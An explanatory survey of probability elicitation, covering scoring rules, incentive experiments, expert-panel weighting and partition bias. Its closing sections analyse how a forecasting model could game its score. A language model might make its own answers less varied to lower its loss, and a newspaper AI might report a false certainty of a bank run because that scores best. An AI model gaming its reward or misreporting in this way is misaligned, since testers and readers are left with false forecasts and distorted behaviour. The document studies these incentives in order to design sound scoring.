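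Sonnemans and Offerman had used a similar correction in 2001. After reporting their beliefs, participants chose among 21 pairs of payments taken from the scoring rule, knowing the chance of each payment. Someone who chose the pair for a 70% report when the chance was 80% would likewise report 70% when they believed the chance was 80%. Nine such choices gave a correction curve for each participant. Among the 18 people with usable curves, the correction changed a report by only 3.6 percentage points on average and moved the overall mean from 60.8% to 60.3%. A single forecast could earn at most about half a dollar, so participants had little reason to worry about risk.

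The correction takes time, and it fails where different beliefs lead to the same report. One participant's curve in the 2001 experiment was flat at 100% for beliefs between 90% and 100%, so Sonnemans and Offerman had to treat that person's reports of 100% as a belief of 95%, the middle of the range. Armantier and Treich's results with dice also imply that a curve measured on simple events would undercorrect reports about complicated ones.

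Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid the correction by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter calculates the loss, such as the squared error, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The reporter wins the prize if the loss is smaller than the random number. A report of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens, which gives the reporter a 96% chance of winning, and 0.64 if it doesn't, which gives a 36% chance.

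These percentages are converted from the payments in the table above. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely has an 84% overall chance of winning the prize if they report 80%, and an 83% chance if they report 70%. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize should want the highest overall chance, however they feel about risk.

In experiments where participants used both rules, Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarised rule than under the quadratic one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result with a separate group for each rule. The binarised rule soon became economists' preferred method, although earlier experiments had cast doubt on whether lottery tickets make people indifferent to risk.

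### Showing people the incentives

The binarised rule does better than the quadratic rule, but people may still misreport their beliefs under it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reasoned that if the incentives work, people who know more about them should report more honestly. They ran ten rounds with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, the experimenters selected a red or a blue urn at random and showed participants the chance of red on a screen, for example three in ten. Participants then reported how likely the urn was to be red, for a prize of $8, and could answer honestly by repeating the number they had been shown.

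The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the largest chance of winning. The four groups in the table had about 60 people each and differed in what else they learned. A "false" report is any number other than the true probability.

| Information about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the truth wasn't 50% | Reports shaded towards 50% when the truth wasn't 50% |
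|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Short verbal description of the prize draw | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Giving people full details roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and those reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. Another 60 people started with no details but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Full details also increased false reports under the ordinary quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true probability wasn't 50%.

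Danz and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk separately and found that they didn't predict who misreported. A more likely explanation is that moving a report toward 50% looks like a good trade. When the true probability of a red urn is 80%, reporting 70% instead raises the chance of winning with a blue urn from 36% to 51% and lowers it with a red urn only from 96% to 91%. The overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point, but participants can see this only if they weight the two changes by 20% and 80%. Some participants wrote that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

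The calculator does the weighting for participants, and removed about a quarter of the false reports in rounds where the truth wasn't 50%. But many people preferred the safer option even when they weren't asked about their beliefs. When 162 other participants chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, knowing that red had a 20% chance, half took a pair that was more even than the best one.

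In these results, participants could read the correct number off the screen. Incentives might help more when people have to work the answer out. Participants also updated their reports after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which is much harder. Giving them full details did less harm here, but it still didn't help. With full details, 33% of the updated reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups.

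The binarised rule shares this problem with another method that in theory works for any attitude to risk, which Sun (2022) tested in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*. In its usual form, people state the chance of winning at which they would swap a bet on the event for a lottery. Revealing the incentives again increased false reports, and participants spent no more time on the task. After reviewing many such tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

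The practical lesson for anyone writing instructions is to tell participants, truthfully, that an accurate report gives them the best chance of winning, perhaps with a short description of the procedure, and to leave out the payoff table. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice because incentives should still work when people examine them closely. They also doubt that participants who got the short description understood what it implied.

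The advice applies only to the instructions, and researchers can still use the rule to grade the reports afterwards. A prompt that asks a language model to maximise its Brier score most resembles the instructions given to the full-information group, but these experiments with people don't show whether such a prompt helps a model.

### Checking reports against choices

Outside experiments with dice and urns, nobody knows what an honest report would be. If events that someone calls 90% likely happen only 60% of the time, the person may be honestly overconfident or may be misreporting, and the score is the same either way.

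Economists often check instead whether people's reports fit their choices, and researchers have begun to do the same with language models. Suppose cooperating in a game is the better choice only if the other player has more than a 30% chance of cooperating. Someone who reports a 60% chance and then refuses to cooperate has made a choice that doesn't fit the report. Armantier and Treich cite a 2008 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker in which some players failed to choose the best action given their stated beliefs, and suggest hedging as one possible reason. Players who earn money from both the game and the forecast can use one to insure against losses in the other. Experimenters can reduce this problem by paying for only one of the two, chosen at random.

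A mismatch between a player's reported belief and their choice in the game doesn't show which was at fault. The player may have reported honestly and then made a mistake in the game, or may care about something besides money. A match is weak evidence too, because reports of 40% and 90% both fit a decision to cooperate in this game. Measuring a belief precisely would take many choices with different thresholds.

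Biased reports can even predict choices well. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund in which men entered a tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident. In the new version, 142 students estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When students weren't given details of the payments, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the gap between men and women in tournament entry from 26 percentage points to 15.

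With full details, the gap in confidence was only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and beliefs explained none of the gap in entry. In both groups, students who gave themselves a better chance of winning were more likely to enter. Both sets of reports would therefore have passed a check of stated beliefs against choices, even though they led to opposite conclusions about confidence.

### The case for plain questions

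If payments distort reports, researchers could ask for probabilities without paying for accuracy. Some of Armantier and Treich's participants received a flat fee of 3,000 francs and imagined the large payments. Their reports were closer to the true probabilities, on average, than those of the control group, but they were noisier and more often ranked the less likely of two events as more likely. Averaging over many people reduces noise but not a shared bias, so this method suits surveys better than advice from a single expert.

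Sonnemans and Offerman found no benefit from paying for accuracy. In their second experiment, participants estimated how much of a wheel of fortune was blue and could watch up to 20 spins, at about three seconds each, before answering. The 33 people on a flat fee watched about as many spins as the 23 people paid by the quadratic rule, and their estimates were about as accurate. But the flat-fee group may have made an effort because they enjoyed the task. Sonnemans and Offerman still prefer to pay for accuracy, because people who divide their attention between a paid decision and an unpaid forecast may neglect the forecast.

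Danz and colleagues cite three studies from 2010 to 2015 in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones. The participants in their own study who weren't given details of the incentives could still win $8 and knew that accuracy would help, so their results aren't evidence in favour of unpaid questions. The survey *A penny for your thoughts* closes by discussing such trade-offs rather than endorsing incentives in general.

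Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. An experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay if it occurs, or ask only whether a probability is above 30%. Niederle and Vesterlund used the first method in 2007, paying people $1 for correctly guessing their own rank, and their conclusions agreed with those from the group that saw no details. People understand such a payment easily and can't hedge by giving a middling answer. The drawback is that people who think red has a 60% chance and people who think it has a 90% chance will both answer "red".

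## How expert panels are questioned and scored

Engineers, regulators and health agencies often need a probability for something that nobody has measured. Someone deciding how strong to build a dam, for example, needs to know more than which outcome an expert thinks most likely. They get the probability by questioning a panel of specialists under a formal procedure called *expert elicitation*. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt at a standard procedure to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which documented its use of expert judgment in 1975. The commission's experts disagreed widely, which left open how to check and combine their answers. One method tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do better, while another brings them together to talk.

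### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the testing method, the *classical model*, in 1988. Its *target questions* are about the unknown quantities that the decision depends on. The experts don't know the answers to the *seed questions*, which come from the same field, but the analysts already know them or will learn them during the study. In a study of the North American Great Lakes, for example, experts estimated how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, before official reports gave the figure.

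Good seed questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results don't predict how well experts judge questions in their own field. Technical questions do distinguish experts from non-experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers clearly outscored students on technical items.

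Experts usually answer each question with three values, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who estimates a catch at 2, 5 and 12 million pounds sees a 5% chance that it was below 2 million, an even chance that it was below 5 million, and a 5% chance that it was above 12 million. The three values divide the scale into four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

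A simple check counts how often the truth falls outside the expert's 90% range. On ten independent seed questions, an expert whose probabilities are right expects one such miss. The chance of three or more is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.07

The chance is about 0.01 for four or more misses and 0.002 for five or more. The *statistical accuracy score*, which older papers call the calibration score, applies the same idea to all four intervals. If s_i is the share of N true answers that fell in interval i and p_i is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

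2N Σ_i s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the score gap of the logarithmic rule. If the expert's probabilities are right, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as large as the one observed, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The following example uses three invented experts with ten seed questions each.

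| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10.6 | 0.01 |

Expert A's counts are as close to the ideal as ten questions allow. Expert B's 90% ranges contained every true answer, but the truth was below B's median nine times out of ten, so B's estimates are consistently too high. Expert C is overconfident, with half the true answers outside the 90% ranges. The score also depends on the number of questions. If C had done equally badly on 20 questions, the score would be about 0.0001, so analysts can directly compare only the scores of experts who answered about the same number of questions.

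An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, just as a forecaster can be calibrated by always quoting the average rainfall. The classical model therefore adds an *information score*, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is relative to a flat background distribution. The background covers every expert's answers and the true value, with 10% added at each end. The score is the same divergence as before, taken between the expert's and the background's probabilities for the four intervals and averaged over questions. Suppose the quantity is the share of a population exposed to a hazard and the background runs from 0 to 1. An expert who gives 0.03, 0.40 and 0.90 has an information score of 0.03, and one who gives 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 has a score of about 2.5.

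An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Within a study, average information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several powers of ten. Narrow ranges therefore can't make up for poor accuracy. If C were three times as informative as A, C would still get only 5% of their joint weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose accuracy scores fall below a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

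In the classical model, experts who score well gain influence instead of the payments used in laboratory experiments. But honest reports maximise the expected score only when there are many seed questions, so the model has a weaker guarantee than the quadratic or logarithmic rule.

The Great Lakes study had nine experts, 13 seed questions and 41 target questions about the damage done by invasive species that arrived on ships. All nine experts had strong credentials, yet their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equally weighted average of their distributions scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted average, which used only two experts, scored 0.93. The two averages gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted average's 90% ranges were 34% wider.

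### Performance weights against equal weights

Many experts score poorly. Colson and Cooke examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 31 of the 33 panels, but the comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies. It also objects to judging the weights by the product of accuracy and information, because the classical model uses that same product to choose its weights.

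Analysts can rarely check the forecasts for the target questions, because panels are usually asked about quantities nobody can measure. Analysts later obtained true values for the targets in only two of the 45 earlier studies. Researchers instead split the seed questions, set the weights with one part and test them on the other. Colson and Cooke did this for the 33 panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), and performance weights gave better results in 26 of them.

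Winning in 26 of 33 panels answers the first objection fairly well, but not the second. A comparison of 62 studies in *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in the magazine Resources, divides its seed questions the same way and also grades the results by the combined score. Splitting is difficult because most panels have about ten seed questions. An analyst can't tell good experts from lucky ones using a small set, and making that set larger leaves too few questions to compare the two averages.

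*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids both problems by simulating experts and testing the combined forecasts on 40 new questions. It uses the *pinball score*, a proper scoring rule for percentiles. A stated 95th percentile gets a penalty of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if it is 10 units below the true value, and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if it is 10 units above it. The expected penalty is smallest when the true value has a 95% chance of being below the stated value.

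In the simulation, performance weights without the optimised cutoff had 13–19% lower penalties than equal weights. With the cutoff, they did little or no better than equal weights, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Weight is often concentrated in real studies too. In 13 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the most commonly used version of the method gave all the weight to one person. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving proven poor performers less weight than for relying on the experts who appear best.

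Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can identify the best expert. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The problem is worse when the questions are related, because an expert who overestimates one fish catch will probably overestimate the next. In one simulated setting with such dependence, 25.5% of experts whose probabilities were correct had an accuracy score below 0.05, instead of the expected rate of about 5%.

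Equal weights avoid these errors and do better than some other shortcuts. Colson and Cooke report that experts' ratings of one another correlate with experience and publications but not with performance. They also warn against averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the percentiles gives 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging percentiles produced accuracy scores below 0.05.

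### The Sheffield method

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which relies on discussion instead of test scores. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley names two difficulties that any such method faces. Experts have to think about uncertainty without being overconfident or underconfident, and someone has to build a whole probability distribution from a few simple judgments.

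In a SHELF workshop, the experts first write down their judgments in private, so that the first speaker doesn't sway the others. These are often a median and two *quartiles*, the values that the truth has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers, and the experts explain why they differ. Finally, the group settles on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The experts can agree on this even if they still disagree about the quantity.

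The facilitator fits a curve to the group's numbers and tells the experts what it implies. Suppose they agree on a median of 30 and quartiles of 20 and 45. Both quartiles differ from the median by a factor of 1.5, so the facilitator can use a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical in ratios. Under the fitted curve, the value has a 5% chance of being below about 11 and a 5% chance of being above about 81. An expert who finds 81 absurd can say so, and the group revises its numbers.

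Discussion can spread evidence that only one expert had, which a formula for weights can't do. But confident or senior people may dominate, and Colson and Cooke note that group methods can fail to prevent this. SHELF also doesn't use seed questions to set weights, so users have to trust the process. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, accepts that judgment is subjective and argues for making it as carefully and scientifically as possible. Scores on seed questions, like any scores, can't show whether experts' numbers match their beliefs.

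### Causes missing from the list

In the classical model and SHELF, experts mostly give points on a numerical scale. When people instead divide 100% among listed possibilities, their answers depend heavily on what is on the list.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. Students read about cars that failed to start and delayed a trip by at least a minute. They estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each cause on the diagram. One group saw six named causes, and two other groups each saw only three of them. Every diagram had a line for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything. The table gives the average answers in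 percent.

| Cause | Full list (93 people) | First short list (29 people) | Second short list (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not listed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not listed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not listed |
| Ignition | 14.4 | not listed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not listed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
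| Share due to "all other", from the full list | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

On the first short list, "all other" should have received 46.8%, because it now also covered the starting system, ignition and mischief. People gave it 14%. If they had completely forgotten the missing causes and rescaled the rest, they would have given it 12.8%, so the warning had almost no effect.

Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only somewhat better. On the same short list, they gave "all other" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for missing causes.

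Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. Unlisted causes don't come to mind easily. Readers may also have assumed that a credible diagram would include every important cause, or been unsure which faults belonged under which heading. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations separately. They found that availability was a broad problem and that unclear headings added to it, but that people's expectations of a credible diagram did not explain the bias.

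### A pull toward equal weights

The number of possibilities listed affects the probabilities people assign, even when the list is complete. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start from an *ignorance prior*, which gives every listed possibility the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. Answers then vary with how the questioner divides up the possibilities, an effect known as *partition dependence*.

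Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*, describe several of the experiments. In one, Fox and Clemen asked two groups of Decision Analysis Society members, whose field includes eliciting probabilities, how many members the society would have in five years. Each group assigned probabilities to five ranges. One group had one range for more than 1,000 members, and its median probability for that range was 12%. The other group had four ranges above 1,000, and its median total for them was 27%.

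The effect is weaker when people know more about the subject. Business students who had studied probability assigned probabilities to four ranges for the year-end close of each of two stock indexes. Either one or three of those ranges covered values of 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, which the students knew almost nothing about, the median probability given to those values was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what equal weights would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

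A simple formula can measure how strong the pull is. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the equal starting point and the person's own support for the event. Let λ be the share of the mixture that comes from the starting point, k the number of lines the event fills, n the total number of lines, and b the person's underlying belief. Then

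stated probability = λ(k/n) + (1 − λ)b

For the NASDAQ, the two medians give 0.25 = 0.25λ + (1 − λ)b and 0.50 = 0.75λ + (1 − λ)b. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives λ = 0.5, so b = 0.25. The same calculation gives λ = 1 for Jakarta and λ = 0.25 for the Decision Analysis Society. These figures are rough because they compare medians from different people. In the colour example, a λ of 0.8 would turn the true frequencies into weights of about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.29, close to the model's stated weights.

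People's estimates still lean toward equal shares after they have seen how often each category occurs. Kelly See, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed people objects of four shapes and two colours flashing on a screen. When people later estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared, their answers leaned toward a quarter for each shape and a half for each colour. A longer and slower viewing period reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

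The wording of a single question can suggest a list of possible outcomes. In a 2003 experiment, Fox and Rottenstreich asked students how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked how likely the week's highest temperature was to come on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this with 603 Americans and got medians of 24% and 15%. They replicated most of the original results, with smaller effects, but found no clear effect for a question about a stock price or for a choice between two payments, in which 21% and 24% of people took the riskier option under the two wordings. Wording therefore has a modest effect, weaker than that of dividing a list in the stock-index experiment.

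The bias also appears when people bet. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the weather in Münster, Germany. Average prices implied a 35.4% chance of a temperature between 20 and 23.9 degrees and a 49.6% chance of a higher one. The price of a single bet on any temperature above 20 degrees should therefore have implied a chance of about 85%, but it implied 71%.

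### Support theory and covering the whole range

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in 1994. In their *support theory*, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Splitting a description into parts can raise its total support. For example, if "an electrical fault" and "anything else" each have a support of 3, an electrical fault gets 50%. If "an electrical fault" is then split into "battery" and "ignition", with a support of 2 each, the two together get 4/7, or 57%, although they cover the same faults.

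Support theory and the ignorance prior both predict that splitting an option into several raises the total probability people assign to it. They differ on what happens when the questioner names the parts but keeps them in one option. Fox and Clemen asked for the probability that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one option did not raise its probability, but listing each school as a separate option did. So when the parts are obvious, the number of options affects people's estimates more than reminding them of the parts does.

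Lists can also counter people's tendency to set ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, 20–50% of true values fall outside them, instead of 2%. In 2010, Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge asked people to divide 100% among intervals covering every possible value, then calculated a range from those probabilities. These ranges contained the true value more often than ranges people stated directly.

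One reason may be that people have to consider values they would otherwise ignore. But people's tendency to give intervals equal weights also widens a distribution, so some of the gain may come from one bias offsetting another. In that case the benefit would depend on how the questioner chose the intervals, and putting many of them in an unlikely region could make the answers worse.

### Practices that carry over to language models

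Panels work best with a precisely defined quantity, such as the pounds of fish landed in a given year. The equivalent for a language model is a sampling frequency with the prompt, the settings and the rule for counting replies all specified, whereas a question like "How likely is red?" specifies none of these.

When a model forecasts its own output, the seed questions would be prompts whose sampling frequencies a tester has already counted. A model can answer 1,546 questions, which is too many for a panel of busy specialists, provided the prompts vary enough that its errors don't repeat. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses seed questions to decide how much weight to give each of several language models. Its version of Cooke's weights helped most when some of the models were unreliable.

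A list of candidate answers also needs an "other" line, because the model may give an answer that isn't listed. People give that line too little weight, and a tester can check whether a model does the same by comparing its weight for "other" with the share of its sampled replies that aren't on the list. The tester can also check for partition dependence, which means that the weights change with how the answers are divided into lines. This involves asking for the weights twice, once with "red" on a single line and once with "crimson", "scarlet" and "other reds" on separate lines, and comparing the total weight for red.

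## Forecasting one's own behaviour

A model that forecasts its own answers can improve its score by changing the answers. In the colour example, honestly reporting weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives an expected quadratic loss of 0.46. If the model instead always answers "red" and reports that it does, the expected loss falls to 0. Both reports are honest, but in the second case the model no longer behaves as it did before it was asked for a forecast.

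### The reward for being predictable

Under the quadratic rule, an honest report has a higher expected loss when the answers are more varied. With three colours, the expected loss, 1 − Σ_i q_i², is highest, at 0.67, when all three are equally common. Under every strictly proper rule, an honest reporter's expected reward is a strictly convex function G of the answer frequencies, so it is highest only when one answer is certain.

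*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a worker who tells a company how likely she is to take photographs tomorrow by day or by night. She expects a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Working by day is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain, and working by night is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. The company also pays her a bonus, calculated with the spherical rule from her forecast and what she then does. The table compares three plans, each with an honest forecast, for maximum bonuses of 5 and 10.

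| Plan | Average value of the work | Average bonus (maximum 5) | Total | Average bonus (maximum 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day in sun, night in rain, coin toss in cloud | 8.8 | 4.12 | 12.92 | 8.25 | 17.05 |
| Day in sun or cloud, night in rain | 8.8 | 4.53 | 13.33 | 9.06 | 17.86 |
| Day in any weather | 8.0 | 5.00 | 13.00 | 10.00 | 18.00 |

With the smaller bonus, the worker does best to give up the coin toss, and she loses nothing by doing so. With the larger bonus, she does best to work by day even in the rain, when a night shift would be worth 8 more to her apart from the bonus. Oka and colleagues proved that a worker who maximises her total under a strictly proper rule always forecasts the probabilities with which she then acts, and that she never needs to act at random. The company therefore gets an honest forecast, but the bonus has changed the behaviour being forecast.

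This may suit a company that has to plan its staffing, but not a tester who wants to know how a model normally answers. A model that has no preference between red and blue is like the worker on a cloudy day, since nothing offsets the reward for always choosing the same one. The model doesn't have to plan this. If training rewards a low quadratic loss and can change the answers as well as the stated weights, making the answers less varied is one way to lower the loss.

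The score gap removes the direct reward, because the gap is zero for every honest report, whether that report gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 or says "always red".

Training on the gap can still change the model's behaviour. The stated weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a gap of 0.14, and training could remove it by correcting the weights or by making the model answer red less often. Training will tend to favour answer frequencies that the model already describes well. Suppose the model's weights always lie 80% of the way from its true frequencies to equal shares. The gap is then 0.64 × Σ_i (q_i − 1/3)², which is about 0.13 in the colour example, 0.43 if the model always answers red, and zero if it gives each colour a third of the time. This model would drift towards equal frequencies, while one that habitually overstates its favourite answer would drift towards giving only that answer.

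Sampling error also gives models with predictable answers better scores. The tester has to estimate the true frequencies from n runs, and the squared distance between an honest report and the observed shares averages (1 − Σ_i q_i²)/n. With ten runs, that is 0.046 for the honest report in the colour example and 0 for a model that always answers red. The tester can remove this bias by subtracting (1 − Σ_i q̂_i²)/(n − 1) from the squared distance, where q̂_i is the observed share of answer i.

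### Paying for forecasts without inviting sabotage

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may give employees a reason to sabotage it, and that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, recount that the US Congress had already shut down a proposed terrorism market over this concern.

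Shi and colleagues identified all the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays. With n forecasters, these rules may, in the worst case, cost the payer on the order of n times as much as a scheme without this protection.

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a milder form of the problem, in which a worker slows down to make a forecast come true. Suppose a manager forecasts that a task will take six days, but the worker could finish it in four. If their score is minus the squared error, finishing in four days scores −4 and waiting until the sixth day scores 0.

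The remedy is to add a term that depends only on the actual completion time. If x′ is the completion time, x̂ is the forecast and no task can take more than ten days, one such score is

−20x′ + 2x′x̂ − x̂²

For a given pace of work, the best forecast is still the expected completion time. But each extra day now lowers the score by 20 − 2x̂ points, so delay is penalised whenever the forecast is below ten days. In the example, finishing on day four scores −68 and waiting until day six scores −84.

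Extra payments like these can steer a worker towards one desired action, but they can't keep a model's answers varied. Suppose a designer adds a fixed payment for each colour to the quadratic score. The expected value of these payments is linear in the model's answer frequencies, so adding it to the strictly convex expected score leaves the total strictly convex. A model that always gives the same colour therefore still gets the highest total. To keep the answers varied, the designer needs a score that depends on the frequencies over many runs, as the score gap does.

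Existing motives can also keep people from changing their behaviour when they bet on it. Di and colleagues analysed two employees who trade in a market on whether their own project will succeed. If hard work has a drawback or benefit of its own, within a certain range, both employees trade honestly and work as they would without the market. If it has neither, they may trade dishonestly and change how hard they work. A language model choosing among equally good colours is closer to the second case.

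### Reports that change the event

A report can also affect the event simply because someone reads it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumes this doesn't happen. The assumption fails when a language model writes its weights and then answers in the same conversation, because it computes the answer from text that includes the weights.

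Let f(p) be the true distribution of outcomes once the reporter has given the report p. A *fixed point* is a report that is still correct after its own effects, so f(p) = p. Suppose a model first states weights for red and blue, then always names the colour with the higher weight, or red if they are equal. Reports of 100% red and 100% blue are both fixed points. A report of 60% red is false, because the model then answers "red" every time. Both fixed points are honest and get a perfect score, so neither honesty nor the score determines which one the model should report.

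Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected loss under the halved quadratic rule for these and two other reports.

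| Reported chance of a run | True chance after the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by reporting that a run is certain. That report is false and raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, although the AI could have honestly reported 10%.

Raising a report slightly above a fixed point has two effects. It makes the report less accurate, but the loss from a tiny inaccuracy is negligible, because the honest report is the bottom of a smooth curve. It also shifts the true probability, and if that makes the outcome more certain, the expected loss falls by an amount that isn't negligible. Some exaggeration therefore pays. Under the quadratic rule for a yes/no event, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

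p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

where f′(p) is the number of percentage points by which the true probability moves when the report moves by one. The error is this influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If the only fixed point is 60% and the influence is 0.2 throughout, the best report is 63.3% and the true probability becomes 60.7%. With an influence of 0.4, the best report is 80% and the true probability is 68%. Once the influence exceeds 0.5, the best report is always 0 or 100%.

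Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability, there are situations in which that fixed point is the only one and a different report scores better. They also proved that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

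For yes/no events, a designer who knows a limit on the reporter's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But every such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might be offered millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. The colour prompt has three outcomes, so no proper rule can guarantee honest weights if the weights affect the answer.

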